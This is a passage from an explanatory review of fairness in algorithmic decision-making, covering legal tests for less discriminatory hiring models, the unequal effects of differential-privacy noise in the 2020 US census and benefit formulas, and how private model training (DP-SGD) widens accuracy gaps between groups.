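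Laufer and colleagues then tried simple retraining on two public data sets. The task with Adult was to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and with German Credit, who is creditworthy. For each kind of model, they trained 10,000 versions and drew up to 100 at random. From those, they chose the version with the smallest difference in selection rates on one part of the data, then tested it on another part not used for training or choosing. They repeated the draw 2,000 times. The changes for Adult are relative to the average model in each draw.

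| Model and search | Change in selection-rate difference | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, new samples | −4.5 points | −1.1 points (not significant) |
| Logistic regression, new samples | −1.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Random forest, new random numbers | −0.6 points | +1.3 points |
| Random forest, new samples | −1.0 points | +1.2 points |

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, a logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, and a random forest combines many trees. The random forests improved slightly on both measures. The logistic regression lost more utility than it gained in equality. On German Credit, a much smaller data set with little initial disparity, none of the changes was significant. These gains would not be enough to fix a model like Model 1, but random retraining is about the crudest way to search for a less discriminatory model, and adding a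 penalty for the disparity might achieve more.

### Whether a gain on past data lasts

A model can look less discriminatory on old records by luck. In the Adult tests, the decision tree that Laufer and colleagues chose had the smallest disparity on new data 73% of the time. For random forests, the figure was 30% to 37%. On German Credit, it was below 2% for every method, hardly better than picking one of 100 models at random. A careful developer will therefore sometimes reject the model that turns out best, and Laufer and colleagues argue against punishing companies for this.

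Claimants can be misled too, because they search for a less discriminatory model after the employer has used its own. With enough data from the old records and on later applicants, an expert could write a rule that selects every successful person in the old records and everyone who applied later. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old records and produce no disparity among the later applicants, but it would be useless for hiring. More plausible versions of such a rule are hard to spot, since a sufficiently complex model can memorise its data. By the time of a trial, the court may have no fresh data for testing the claimant's model.

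Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the original in future use, with a significantly smaller disparity. This is easier to judge if the alternative is the same type of model as the employer's. If the employer uses a simple formula and the claimant proposes a huge neural network, the court should be more sceptical of the network's results on old data.

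The right data also depends on what the court is deciding. Suppose two models looked equal before launch and the employer picked one arbitrarily, but data from later applicants showed that the other had a smaller disparity. It seems unfair to hold the employer liable for a difference it could not have seen, but just as wrong to let it keep the worse model. Laufer and colleagues leave this tension unresolved, but Title VII's wording offers a partial answer. The claimant wins only if the employer "refuses" to adopt the alternative, and an employer that switches promptly has not refused.

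### Proving that an alternative exists

Claimants rarely have the data or computing power to build a rival to a large model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate whether a better model exists without having to build one. The method uses two measures, the difference in selection rates between groups and the prediction loss, which is larger when a model is confidently wrong. For each difference in selection rates, there is a lowest loss that models of a given size can achieve, and these points form a curve. If the employer's model is far from the curve, a less discriminatory model with the same loss should exist.

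Tracing this curve directly would require training many large models, so Cen and colleagues derived a formula for it. In the formula, a larger model or more training data lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. A claimant could use the formula as follows.

1. Train several small models on a small sample of the employer's training data, each with a different penalty for the difference in selection rates.
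2. Plot the results on separate test data and trace the lowest losses.
3. Fit the formula's seven constants to that curve, preferably using models of several sizes.
4. Enter the size of the employer's model and of its training data, and calculate how far the employer's model is from the predicted curve.

The term for model size is often proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, so making a model 100 times larger shrinks the term to one-tenth of its size. A claimant could in principle estimate the seven constants from only seven small models.

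The evidence for the method is still thin. Cen and colleagues tested it on 10,000 artificial records with 20 inputs each. They trained three models with each of 100 penalties, far more than seven models in total, and they varied the size of the models but not the amount of data. The predicted curves were close to the measured ones. But more than one set of constants fitted the same results, and an employer's expert would attack this because the employer's model could be at a different distance from the curve under each set.

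A claimant would also need a sample of the training data, and the *Mobley* claimants' failure to get customers' data from Workday suggests that a court may not grant access to one. Cen and colleagues admit that judges might not accept a curve as proof of an alternative, but suggest that it could at least support a request for more access. That is probably its most realistic use, because a curve does not identify a specific practice for the employer to adopt or refuse.

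### Who should search, and how much accuracy an alternative may lose

Emily Black and co-authors, whose proposal Cen and colleagues discuss, argue instead that a company should have to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model before it launches one. This is sensible because the company has the data and can change the model most cheaply before launch. Retraining an ordinary hiring model 100 times may cost very little, though the same search would be expensive for a very large model. Cen and colleagues want claimants to be able to check the result even if the duty to search moves to companies.

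Title VII does not impose this duty. Watkins and colleagues reported in 2022 that regulators might ask a lender for evidence that it had chosen the least discriminatory of all the models that offered "sufficient value". An employer that buys its model may not be able to search for a less discriminatory one. Barocas and Selbst doubted that a court would say such an employer had refused an alternative, since it cannot alter the vendor's software. But the employer can still change the cutoff or buy a different product, so buying the model should not settle whether it refused an alternative.

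How much accuracy an alternative may lose is also unsettled. Laufer and colleagues allow no loss, and the Office of Legal Counsel (2026) likewise requires equal effectiveness. Cen and colleagues ask only for "comparable performance", and the lending standard of "sufficient value" could be even looser.

Suppose a claimant finds Model 3, which selects 42 people from group A (38 of them capable) and 34 from group B (22 of them capable). It selects 60 capable people, as the other two models do, but makes 36 errors instead of 35. Its ratio of selection rates is 0.81, so it passes the four-fifths rule. If the law allows no loss of accuracy, the employer can keep Model 1, with its ratio of 0.36, to avoid one additional bad hire.

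Such a strict rule would also be difficult to apply. When a developer tests a model on 200 applicants, its measured accuracy can easily be five points too high or too low, so a difference of half a point means little. Courts will have to tolerate small losses of accuracy, whatever wording they adopt. Larger losses create a real conflict. If Model 3 made 60 errors, the employer would have a good reason to reject it, and a judge would need to know how much poor work or how many unpaid loans those errors would cause. American law does not specify how to weigh that harm against a smaller disparity, whereas courts applying the British proportionality test are expected to weigh the two openly.

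### Using race in the search

A developer cannot compare models' effects on racial groups without racial data. An employer that chooses a model partly because of those effects might therefore face a disparate treatment claim. The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, about New Haven's decision to discard its firefighters' promotion exams.

On the 2003 exam for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The city had eight vacancies, and under its rules only the ten highest scorers, all of them white, were eligible. After the city refused to use the results, 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

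The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them five to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that rejecting the results because of race was disparate treatment unless the city had a valid defence. The city needed a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would be liable for disparate impact if it used the results. A good-faith fear of being sued was not enough, but the city did not have to prove that it would have lost.

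The pass rates alone did not provide that basis, even though they fell well below the four-fifths threshold. New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative. The company that wrote the exams had interviewed officers and observed their work, and the Court found no strong evidence of either. This legal standard is awkward for employers, because evidence that would justify discarding a selection tool could also help rejected applicants sue over it.

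Kennedy wrote, however, that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Choosing Model 2 over Model 1 before either has scored a real applicant fits that description fairly well, because nobody has earned a result yet and Model 2 applies one rule and one cutoff to everyone without using race.

Adjusting scores by group is much riskier. Suppose the employer keeps Model 1 but lowers the cutoff for group B from 80 to 70. Two applicants with identical records could then get different decisions because of their race. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from altering employment test results, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. It states no exception for employers trying to reduce a disparity.

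Adding a penalty during training is harder to classify because the training program uses race to set the model's weights, but the finished model does not use race to score anyone. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* argues that courts should accept some fairness techniques without treating them as disparate treatment. An opponent could reply that the program may reward proxies for race, for example by adding points for attending a school whose students were mostly from group B. That objection is more serious if attending the school is unrelated to performance.

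The timing of a switch between models also matters. If the employer switches from Model 1 to Model 2 after telling applicants their results, at least ten people in group A lose a place, much as the New Haven firefighters did in *Ricci*. Switching only for future applicants is safer. But *Ricci* did not involve choosing among models, and Cen and colleagues cite research suggesting that uncertainty about the case discourages employers from looking for alternatives.

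An employer can have a racial motive even when it chooses between models early on, and the pending *Montgomery County* case could make that motive legally riskier for public employers. The employer's best defence is that Models 1 and 2 are equally good at finding capable people. A rejected applicant from group A may object to the reason for choosing Model 2, but would struggle to claim a right to Model 1, because the employer might never have had it if training had started from different random numbers.

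## How noise in published counts falls unequally on groups

A statistical agency can add noise in the same way to every figure it publishes and still distort the figures for small groups far more. An error of 14 people hardly changes a count of 2,000, but it can make a count of 20 useless. If officials use the noisy counts to draw voting districts or distribute money, their rules can turn random errors into predictable gains for some places and losses for others.

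### What differential privacy guarantees

Suppose a town reports that 20 of its residents belong to a small ethnic group. Someone who knows the ethnicity of every resident but one can work out the last person's from the total. Differential privacy limits what such a person can learn by making the published figure partly random. A method M satisfies it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results S,

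Pr[M(D) falls in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) falls in S]

The formula also holds with the two data sets swapped, so one person's record cannot raise or lower the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 22,000 when ε is 10.

The simplest way to protect a count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, in which an error of y has probability density

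(ε/2) × e^(−ε|y|)

One person changes a count by at most 1. The density at a published figure of 25 is proportional to e^(−5ε) if the true count is 20, and to e^(−6ε) if it is 19. The first is e^ε times the second, the largest ratio that differential privacy allows for any published figure. When ε is small, someone who sees the figure 25 therefore learns very little about the twentieth resident.

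Errors from Laplace noise average zero and have a standard deviation of √2/ε. When ε is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14 people, which is 71% of a count of 20 but 0.7% of a count of 2,000. Pujol, McKenna and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data* that no differentially private method can reliably tell small counts apart when ε is low, because the privacy guarantee requires hiding small differences.

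Epsilon is also a budget, because the epsilons of tables published with separate noise add up. An agency with a large overall budget may therefore have little left for the table used to decide who gets a particular benefit.

### How random errors become systematic

Laplace noise often turns a small count negative. A true count of 5 comes out below zero about 30% of the time at an epsilon of 0.1. Agencies don't like to publish negative numbers of people, so they usually raise these results to zero, which removes some of the downward errors and leaves all the upward ones. Fioretto, Tran and Van Hentenryck (2021), in *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens*, proved that a true count of x then averages

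x + (1/2ε) × e^(−εx)

A count of 5 averages about 8, and a count of 20 averages 20.7. A count of 200 barely changes.

Removing negative results from noisy counts can cause a small minority to be undercounted where it is most concentrated. Suppose 500 members of a minority live in one neighbourhood, and another 100 neighbourhoods have 5 members each. After the agency removes negative results, the 100 small counts add up to about 803 instead of 500. If the agency also keeps the minority's citywide total at 1,000, it has to scale all the counts down, which reduces the large community's count from 500 to about 384 and makes the minority look more scattered than it is.

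Cutoffs cause a separate problem, even if nobody changes the negative results. Suppose a place needs a count of 100 to qualify for a benefit. If its true count is 110, it loses the benefit whenever the error is below −10, about 18% of the time at an epsilon of 0.1. A place with a true count of 1,100 and a cutoff of 1,000 is also 10% above its cutoff, but it loses the benefit only about once in 44,000 draws.

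A place with a count of 90 has the same 18% chance of qualifying by mistake, so the errors roughly balance when a rule has a single cutoff, but not when it requires two conditions. If noise causes an error on each condition 18% of the time, independently, a place that meets both loses the benefit 33% of the time, while a place that meets neither gets it only about 3% of the time. Fioretto and colleagues proved more generally that when conditions are joined by "and", errors are most common for places that truly qualify.

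Errors that average zero can still hurt a particular place, because the agency normally draws the noise once and officials may rely on the result for years.

### The method used in the 2020 US census

The law requires the U.S. Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential. From 1990 to 2010, its main method of disclosure avoidance, or keeping published figures from revealing individuals, was swapping. Software exchanged the records of some households, especially unusual ones, with those of similar households in other blocks, the smallest areas in the census. According to *Census TopDown* (2022), an internal study later found that Bureau staff could reconstruct the 2010 answers of tens of millions of people and identify them correctly. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) reports that the Bureau decided in 2017 that its older methods would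 not protect the next census.

*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes the replacement, which takes four steps to produce the figures that states use to draw voting districts.

1. The program sorts the people in each area into 2,016 categories, which combine 63 racial combinations, Hispanic origin, voting age and type of housing. It does this for the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks. The blocks alone have nearly 12 billion categories between them, so almost all the true counts are zero.
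2. It adds random whole numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, the discrete Gaussian, to these counts and to various subtotals. This distribution produces fewer extreme errors than Laplace noise.
3. Starting with the nation, it finds whole numbers, none of them negative, that fit the noisy counts as closely as possible. It then does the same for the states, whose figures must add up to the national ones, and continues down to the blocks.
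4. It writes an artificial record for every person and housing unit to match the final figures, and the Bureau builds its published tables from those records.

The Bureau measured its budget with rho, a relative of epsilon that suits Gaussian noise. The final total was 2.63, with 2.56 for data about people and 0.07 for data about housing. The Bureau also announced an equivalent epsilon of 19.61, far looser than the 0.1 in the examples above. Taken alone, that epsilon would let one person's record change a probability by a factor of about 300 million. Abowd and colleagues warn that a single epsilon gives a very incomplete picture of the protection.

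Even this large budget leaves a lot of noise in the smallest figures, because the Bureau has to divide it among so many figures. Blocks received only about 4% of the budget for data about people. Using the formula Abowd and colleagues give, the noise added to each detailed count in a block had a standard deviation of about 3, and the true value of most of those counts was zero.

Three kinds of total stayed exact: the population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico; the number of housing units in each block; and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and student halls, in each block. The number of people living in each block, which swapping had preserved, did not stay exact.

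Removing negative counts had the expected effect when the Bureau ran the final settings on 2010 data.

| True population of the block | Median error in its published population |
|---|---|
| 0 | +2 |
| 1 to 9 | +1 |
| 10 to 99 | 0 |
| 100 to 999 | −5 |
| 1,000 or more | −26 |

Racially diverse areas also lost people. The most diverse fifth of block groups lost an average of 2.9 people each, while the least diverse fifth gained 1.7. A likely reason is that an area where nearly everyone belongs to one group has more empty categories, and a count of zero can only rise. The bias is small relative to the average block group's population, which was about 1,400 in 2010. But it is systematic, and it remained even after the Bureau changed the third step partly to reduce it.

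An agency can also choose to protect the accuracy of a particular group's figures. Tribal lands often cross county lines, which would have made their counts unusually noisy, so the Bureau gave American Indian and Alaska Native areas their own branch of the design's hierarchy in each state that had them.

### Redistricting and minority counts

The noise was controversial before the Bureau had published anything. *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024) recounts that Alabama sued to stop it, arguing among other things that the noise would make it harder to draw districts that protect minority voters.

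Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, made the most detailed case against the new method. They used test data released in April 2021, for which the Bureau had applied the method to the 2010 census with epsilons of 12.2 and 4.5. They compared the test data with the original 2010 figures and used a computer to draw thousands of realistic district maps from each version. They assumed that mapmakers would treat the noisy figures as correct, as mapmakers have always done with census data.

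At the looser setting, the average voting precinct's population changed by 18 people, or about 1%, but racially mixed precincts tended to lose people while precincts dominated by one group gained them. Congressional districts changed by 308 people on average, and two in and around Philadelphia changed by about 2,150. States must normally make congressional districts almost exactly equal in population. Of 10,000 Pennsylvania maps whose districts were equal to within 0.1% on the noisy data, 9,915 broke that limit on the original figures.

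The clearest harm to minority voters appeared in East Ramapo, a New York school district that had recently lost a voting rights case over its board elections. Kenny and colleagues drew 10,000 possible maps of nine wards and estimated each voter's race from their name and the racial makeup of their block, much as an expert in the case had done. On the original data, 6,774 maps had two wards where most registered voters were Black or Hispanic, but 58% of those maps appeared to have fewer than two once noise was added. The noise never made a map appear to have more such wards than it had.

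In August 2021 the Bureau released test data with the final settings, and Kenny and colleagues repeated their analysis. The errors in congressional districts shrank almost tenfold, ranging from a loss of 216 people to a gain of 319. The bias against mixed precincts fell by about half. Some of it remained because precincts are not a level in the Bureau's hierarchy, so the program never fitted their totals directly. Results about race from simulated maps still differed in some districts, including parts of the South Carolina House and the Mississippi Senate.

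The Bureau's own tests were more reassuring. It aimed to measure the population share of an area's largest racial or ethnic group to within five percentage points at least 95% of the time in places with 500 or more people. Abowd and colleagues report that the final settings met this target even in places with 200 to 249 people, and in all 73 example areas supplied by the Justice Department. In the plans they checked, districts where a minority group's share was near 50% changed by only a handful of people, and the share was as likely to move above 50% as below it.

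These results don't really contradict the East Ramapo findings. The Bureau checked population counts in existing plans, while Kenny and colleagues put data for census blocks, the smallest areas, into a formula that estimates people's race and then drew new maps. Errors can build up in one direction in this kind of analysis. The Bureau's target is also fairly loose for a small minority. In a town of 500 where 90% of people belong to one group, an error of five percentage points is 25 people, which is half the number outside that group.

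The 2021 study has a harder problem with its benchmark, the original 2010 figures. They gave exact block populations, so they were a sound basis for measuring errors in district size, but swapping had already altered their racial counts. A difference in racial counts between the two versions could come from swapping as easily as from the new method.

Most of the same team addressed this two years later in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023). In April 2023 the Bureau had released noisy counts from a test on 2010 data, before the program removed negative values and made the totals add up. Because the errors in those counts average zero, researchers can estimate the bias in the published figures by averaging the gap between the two over thousands of areas, without seeing the confidential data. The study found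 that both methods were nearly unbiased on average and about equally accurate. Both made substantially larger errors for Hispanic and multiracial people, and could make large errors relative to population in small places.

This weakens the claim that the new method is worse for minorities than swapping was, though an average over thousands of areas can hide a bias in a few of them. It also means that the accuracy gap already existed under swapping, before differential privacy. Outsiders couldn't measure it properly then because the Bureau kept the swapping rate secret.

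### Language assistance and school funds

A benefit that depends on one local count lacks the protection that districts get from pooling the errors of many blocks. For example, the Voting Rights Act requires some counties and towns to provide ballots and other election materials in a minority language. A place qualifies if more than 5% or more than 10,000 of its voting-age citizens speak the language and have limited English, and if the group's illiteracy rate is above the national average.

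Pujol and colleagues used the 2016 figures for Spanish speakers in 5,180 counties and towns as the ground truth. By those figures, 175 of the places qualified. They added Laplace noise 1,000 times at each of four values of epsilon and counted how often each place was still classified correctly.

| Epsilon | Qualifying places that got the right answer more than 95% of the time | Worst-treated place |
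|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Above 95% |
| 1 | 92% | About 55% |
| 0.1 | 74% | About 37% |
| 0.01 | 33% | About 37% |

At an epsilon of 0.1, Maricopa County, Arizona, with more than four million people, qualified every time, while Knox County, Texas, with fewer than 4,000, qualified only 63% of the time. Both received the same kind of noise, but Knox was much closer to the cutoffs.

A more sophisticated method, which groups places with similar counts and smooths their figures, reduced the average error but made results worse for some places. At an epsilon of 0.01, its figures were 30% more accurate overall than those with plain Laplace noise, yet a few places that should have qualified never did, because the method had blended them with places that should not have qualified. An agency that judges its method only by average error could easily miss these errors.

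Officials could instead change the rule. Pujol and colleagues suggest estimating the probability that a place truly qualifies, given its noisy figures, and providing assistance whenever that probability is high enough. At an epsilon of 1, this could raise the worst-treated place's chance of receiving assistance from 54% to 80%. It would also increase the number of places providing materials unnecessarily from 334 to about 870. That trade seems reasonable if printing extra ballots does less harm than leaving citizens with ballots they can't read, but legislators would probably have to approve the change.

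School funding follows a different pattern because it has no single cutoff. The federal Title I programme divides money in proportion to the number of children from poor families in each district, weighted by the state's spending per pupil. Pujol and colleagues simulated this using noisy counts of children eligible for free school lunches. They raised negative noisy counts to zero, so small districts gained money on average and large ones lost it. At an extremely strict epsilon of 0.001, the largest districts in Michigan lost about half their money, but at 0.1 they lost only 0.05%. Florida, which has fewer small districts, saw little change at 0.1.

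The smallest Michigan districts clearly gain, but the paper's figure of a tenfold gain at an epsilon of 0.1 looks too high. The paper also reports that the smallest district had 8 eligible children. By the formula above, a true count of 8 becomes about 10 on average, a gain of 28%.

They also calculated that the programme would need about 8% more money at an epsilon of 0.1, and nearly six times its budget at 0.001, to ensure with 95% confidence that no district lost money because of the noise.

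These comparisons are between places, so they don't directly measure harm to a racial group. Whether a minority loses depends on where its members live. A group concentrated in large urban districts would lose slightly under the school formula, while one concentrated in small rural counties would be more likely to miss out on language assistance.

### Why the formula matters

Fioretto and colleagues explain why the same noise is harmless in one formula and biased in another. For a smooth formula with one noisy input, the average error in the result is roughly

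½ × variance of the noise × curvature of the formula

Curvature, the second derivative, measures how sharply the formula bends at the true value. A grant of $500 per child rises in a straight line with the count, so its curvature is zero and the errors average out. The Title I formula bends because a district's own count is also part of the total used to calculate every district's share. In a simulation of New York school districts, some large districts got up to $42,000 too little on average. The estimated gap between the districts that gained most and those that lost most fell from about $43,000 at an epsilon of 0.001 to under $900 at 0.1.

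Noise also distorts percentages, most sharply when the counts are small. Fioretto and colleagues compare three counties where the share of people with limited English is close to the 5% cutoff: 4 of 80 in Loving County, Texas; 30 of 600 in Terrell County, Texas; and 160 of 3,305 in Union County, New Mexico. At an epsilon of 0.1, the bias from dividing by a noisy count would raise Loving's average published share only from 5% to about 5.2%. Random error is a much bigger problem. An error of about 14 people in the numerator alone would move Loving's share by 18 percentage points, making the published figure close to worthless, while Terrell's would move by 2.4 points and Union's by 0.4.

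An agency could avoid the bias by calculating each grant from the true counts and adding noise to the grant instead. That works for a single programme, but the Census Bureau publishes one set of figures for thousands of uses, many of which it can't foresee.

### Noise beside the errors already in the data

All these simulations treat the original figures as correct, but censuses miss some people and count others twice, and surveys reach only a sample. Abowd and colleagues found that privacy noise changed a county's total population by fewer than 2 people on average, compared with 964 for simulated errors from missing people or counting them twice. For blocks, the two were about equal, at 4.8 and 5.4 people.

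Steed's *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy* makes a similar comparison for Title I, which distributed more than $11.6 billion in 2021 according to *Impacts of Differential Privacy* (2023). Existing data errors misdirected far more money than a simulated privacy method did, and those errors particularly disadvantaged marginalised groups.

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which helps explain why privacy noise can add so little. Suppose sampling gives a district's count of poor children a standard deviation of 100. Privacy noise with a standard deviation of 14 raises it only to √(100² + 14²), or about 101. But if the sampling error is only 10, the same noise raises it to about 17. Noise that has a small effect nationally can therefore still have a large effect in places where the sampling error was small.

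In *Technical Comment on "Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy"*, Cui, Gong and colleagues criticise how Steed estimated these errors. They argue that the estimator is inadmissible, meaning that another estimator never does worse on average and sometimes does better, and that the underlying probability model is inconsistent. They accept the broader point that poor data can distort policy, so their criticism mainly makes the exact amounts less certain.

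Steed also found that changes to the funding rules could reduce the unequal effects of both kinds of error. For example, if a programme used the mean of three years' separately noised counts instead of the latest count, the standard deviation of the privacy noise would fall from 14 to about 8, and independent sampling errors would shrink in the same proportion.

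## How private model training affects accuracy for different groups

Outsiders can sometimes tell from a model's output whose records were used to train it. To prevent this, a company can add noise during training. The noise usually makes the model less accurate, and in many experiments accuracy fell far more for rare or unusual groups than for common ones. Researchers disagree about how much of that loss better training can avoid.

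### How DP-SGD works

Developers normally train a neural network by making many small changes to its adjustable values to reduce its errors. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits how much any one record can influence those changes. It repeats five steps, often thousands of times.

1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example, calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each adjustable value to reduce the error on that example. Gradients tend to be longer for examples the model gets badly wrong.
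3. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed cap, C, to length C, without changing its direction.
4. Add up the capped gradients, then add random noise to every number in the total.
5. Divide by the number of examples and move the model a small step in the resulting direction.

If gᵢ is the gradient for example i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length and b is the number of examples in the batch, the result before the final step is

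(1/b) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

The noise has a standard deviation of zC, where the developer chooses z. One example can change the total by at most C, so noise in proportion to C can hide that change. Each step uses some of the privacy budget, so longer training requires a larger epsilon or more noise. DP-SGD satisfies a slightly looser form of differential privacy, which adds a small amount, δ, such as one in a million, to the probability limit.

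Suppose a batch has 95 examples from group A and 5 from group B. The model already fits group A fairly well, so group A's gradients have length 2, while group B's have length 12. Gradients within each group point the same way, but the two groups' gradients are at right angles, so the model learns nothing about one group from the other. The cap is 1 and z is 0.8.

| | Group A's total | Group B's total | Group B's share |
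|---|---|---|---|
| Before capping | 190 | 60 | 24% |
| After capping | 95 | 5 | 5% |

Capping halves group A's contribution but cuts group B's to a twelfth of its original size. The noise in each group's direction has a standard deviation of 0.8, which is under 1% of group A's contribution but 16% of group B's. Group B would lose less if its gradients pointed the same way as group A's, because the model could then learn about group B from group A's examples.

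### The first experiments

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2019) was the first paper to report that DP-SGD can widen accuracy gaps between groups. It compared models trained with and without DP-SGD on several tasks.

| Task | Common group | Rare group | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | About 6,000 images of each other digit | 500 images of "8" | 6.23 |
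| Judging whether tweets are positive | 60,000 in Standard American English | 1,000 in African-American English | 3.87 and 8.99 |
| Identifying gender from faces | 29,500 lighter-skinned faces | 500 darker-skinned faces | Target below 10 |
| Classifying plants and animals | 20,574 images of birds | 1,119 images of ray-finned fish | 4.67 |

The ordinary model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. The private model recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s, so the gap grew from 2 percentage points to 21. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, and early in training their average gradient had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. Capping gradients without adding noise reduced accuracy on the 8s to 93%, as did adding noise without capping. Most of the loss therefore came from combining the two, which DP-SGD has to do because noise without a cap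 provides no privacy guarantee.

Private training also reduced accuracy more on African-American English and on darker-skinned faces than on the common groups. But rarity matters less when a group's data is easy to learn. The animal classifier generally did worse on small classes, but it did well on reptiles, which were also fairly rare. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained models to predict the next word in Reddit posts, the private model did much better than the ordinary one for users with extremely small vocabularies, because it tended to predict very common words.

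These experiments are a better guide to how DP-SGD works than to how much harm it would do in practice. Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, object that the experimenters confused groups with predicted outcomes in some tests and made some groups rare by deleting data. The tweet test was also artificial. To make the task easier to learn, the experimenters added an emoji indicating both sentiment and dialect to about 90% of the tweets. In the face test, the darker-skinned faces came from a different collection, so other differences between the photographs may have contributed to the gap.

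### Why the gap widens

DP-SGD can widen the accuracy gap between groups even when they are the same size. Yao and Juarez's survey *SoK* describes an experiment by Esipova and colleagues in which this happened with 14,000 men and 14,000 women. The simplest explanation for the wider gap, that a rare group has too few examples to overcome the noise, does not account for this result. In a test of smile detection by Farrand and colleagues, the gap grew substantially only when one group outnumbered the other by 999 to 1.

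Capping can explain an accuracy gap between groups of equal size. Depeng Xu and colleagues found that groups with more complex data can have longer gradients, which capping shortens more. If the batch in the example had 50 people from each group, capping would still cut group B's share of the total from 86% to 50%.

Esipova and colleagues concluded that most of the harm from capping comes from changing the direction of the total rather than its length. In the original example, the total points about 18 degrees away from group A's direction before capping and only 3 degrees after it. Dividing every gradient by 12 would also keep them all within the cap, but it would preserve the direction and group B's 24% share. Group A's total would then be about 16, so the noise would be 5% of it. Group B would be just as exposed to the noise as before, because its total would still be 5 and the noise would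 still be 16% of it.

Noise also moves the boundary between the people a model accepts and those it rejects. A group with many people near that boundary gets more errors, much as places near a benefit cutoff do when officials use noisy counts. Mangold and colleagues proved that noise can widen the gap between groups by at most an amount proportional to √p/n, where p is the number of adjustable values and n is the number of training examples. Ten times as much data lowers that limit to a tenth. This fits a study of a private model trained on nearly 200,000 medical images, which found no significant widening. Yao and Juarez conclude that only a small data set combined with groups at very different distances from the boundary may be enough to widen the gap.

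Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derived three causes within one mathematical model: weak features, capping and a small share of the data. They analysed a simple image network in which each example has a feature that identifies its class and a patch of random background. For each group, their upper limit on the error caused by privacy noise is proportional to

1 / (γ × Λ × F)

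Here γ is the group's share of the training data. The feature-to-noise ratio F is the strength of the group's feature divided by the standard deviation of the privacy noise. The capping factor Λ is C divided by the sum of the feature's strength and the typical length of the background. A stronger feature therefore leads to more capping, but it still lowers the limit overall.

Xu and Chen tested this on artificial data in which the best-placed group had a feature strength of 4 and made up 44% of the examples, while the worst-placed group had a feature strength of 0.5 and made up 11%. The background had a length of about 2. The formula's limit on error is about 13 times as high for the worst-placed group. A factor of 4 comes from its smaller share of the data, and a factor of about 3.3 comes from its weaker feature, after allowing for capping. The actual errors need not differ by that much,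 because the formula gives only an upper limit, but the gaps between groups did widen as the noise increased.

The evidence from real images is less direct. As Xu and Chen shrank handwritten digits by adding wider borders, accuracy at an epsilon of 3 fell from 97% to 86%. A model trained without privacy noise would probably also do worse on smaller digits, so the noise may explain only part of the fall. The proof covers only two-layer networks and assumes that the features are strong compared with the noise.

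Training first on public data can reduce the loss of accuracy, but the public data has to resemble the private data. When Xu and Chen rotated the private images by 67.5 degrees, the accuracy of a larger network trained this way fell from 91% to 37%.

### Tuning models for private training

A developer must choose training settings such as the size of each step and the number of passes through the data. Most early studies reused the settings that worked best for an ordinary model to train the private one. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues instead searched for the best settings for each kind of training.

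They used five data sets on income, employment, bar exam results and re-arrest, and compared groups defined by both race and sex. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows the difference in AUC between the best-served and worst-served groups.

| Data set | Ordinary model | Private, reused settings | Private, tuned |
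|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| ACS Income | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| ACS Employment | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| LSAC (bar exam) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Compas (re-arrest) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The tuned private model had a smaller gap than the ordinary one on three of the five data sets, and the largest difference in selection rates between groups fell on all five. With reused settings, the private model for Compas had an overall AUC of 0.53, so it had learned almost nothing. Some losses attributed to privacy in earlier studies may therefore have come from poor settings.

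Tuning uses some of the privacy budget, because each trial learns from the data. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues estimated a total epsilon of 27, of which the final model used only 5. Some of their groups were also very small, so the figures for the worst-served group are imprecise. The training data from the Adult dataset, for example, included only 125 American Indian women.

In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested whether tuning also reduces gaps in accuracy. They used six data sets, an epsilon of 5 and up to 384 combinations of settings, and trained each model five times. When they reused settings for the private model, they still chose the best cap. The table gives accuracy gaps in percentage points for five of the data sets.

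| Task and groups | Ordinary model | Private, reused settings | Private, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income, women and men | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Compas: re-arrest, women and men | 4.9 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
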